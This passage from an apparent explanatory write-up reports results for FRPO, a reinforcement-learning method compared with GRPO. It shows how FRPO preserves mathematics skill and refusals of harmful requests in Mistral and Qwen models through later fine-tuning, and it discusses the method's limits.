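| FRPO, τ = 10 | 73.0 | 44.5 | 62.2 |
| FRPO, τ = 2 | 73.0 | 64.5 | 62.4 |
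| FRPO, τ = 0.5 | 73.4 | 53.6 | 61.8 |
| FRPO, τ = 0.1 | 71.6 | 54.6 | 61.7 |

At τ = 2, the model kept 22 more points in mathematics than after GRPO and learned coding equally well. The coding stage used LoRA because full fine-tuning had substantially lowered the mathematics score. The table therefore shows protection against a fairly mild form of later training.

FRPO also made refusals of harmful requests more durable. The team used FRPO or GRPO to train Mistral and Qwen assistants on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, then fine-tuned them on general instructions or school mathematics. After fine-tuning, the FRPO models refused harmful requests more often than the GRPO models. Mistral's scores on mathematics, knowledge, instruction following and coding were similar with both methods. When the later training was RL for helpfulness, a smaller τ preserved safety better but made the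 model slightly less helpful.

FRPO adds almost no computation to GRPO and requires no special steps from whoever fine-tunes the model later. But it protects only the behaviour that its reward measures. A developer who used it to train helpfulness would make the helpfulness more durable, and would still need replay, anchors or another safeguard to preserve translation and coding.
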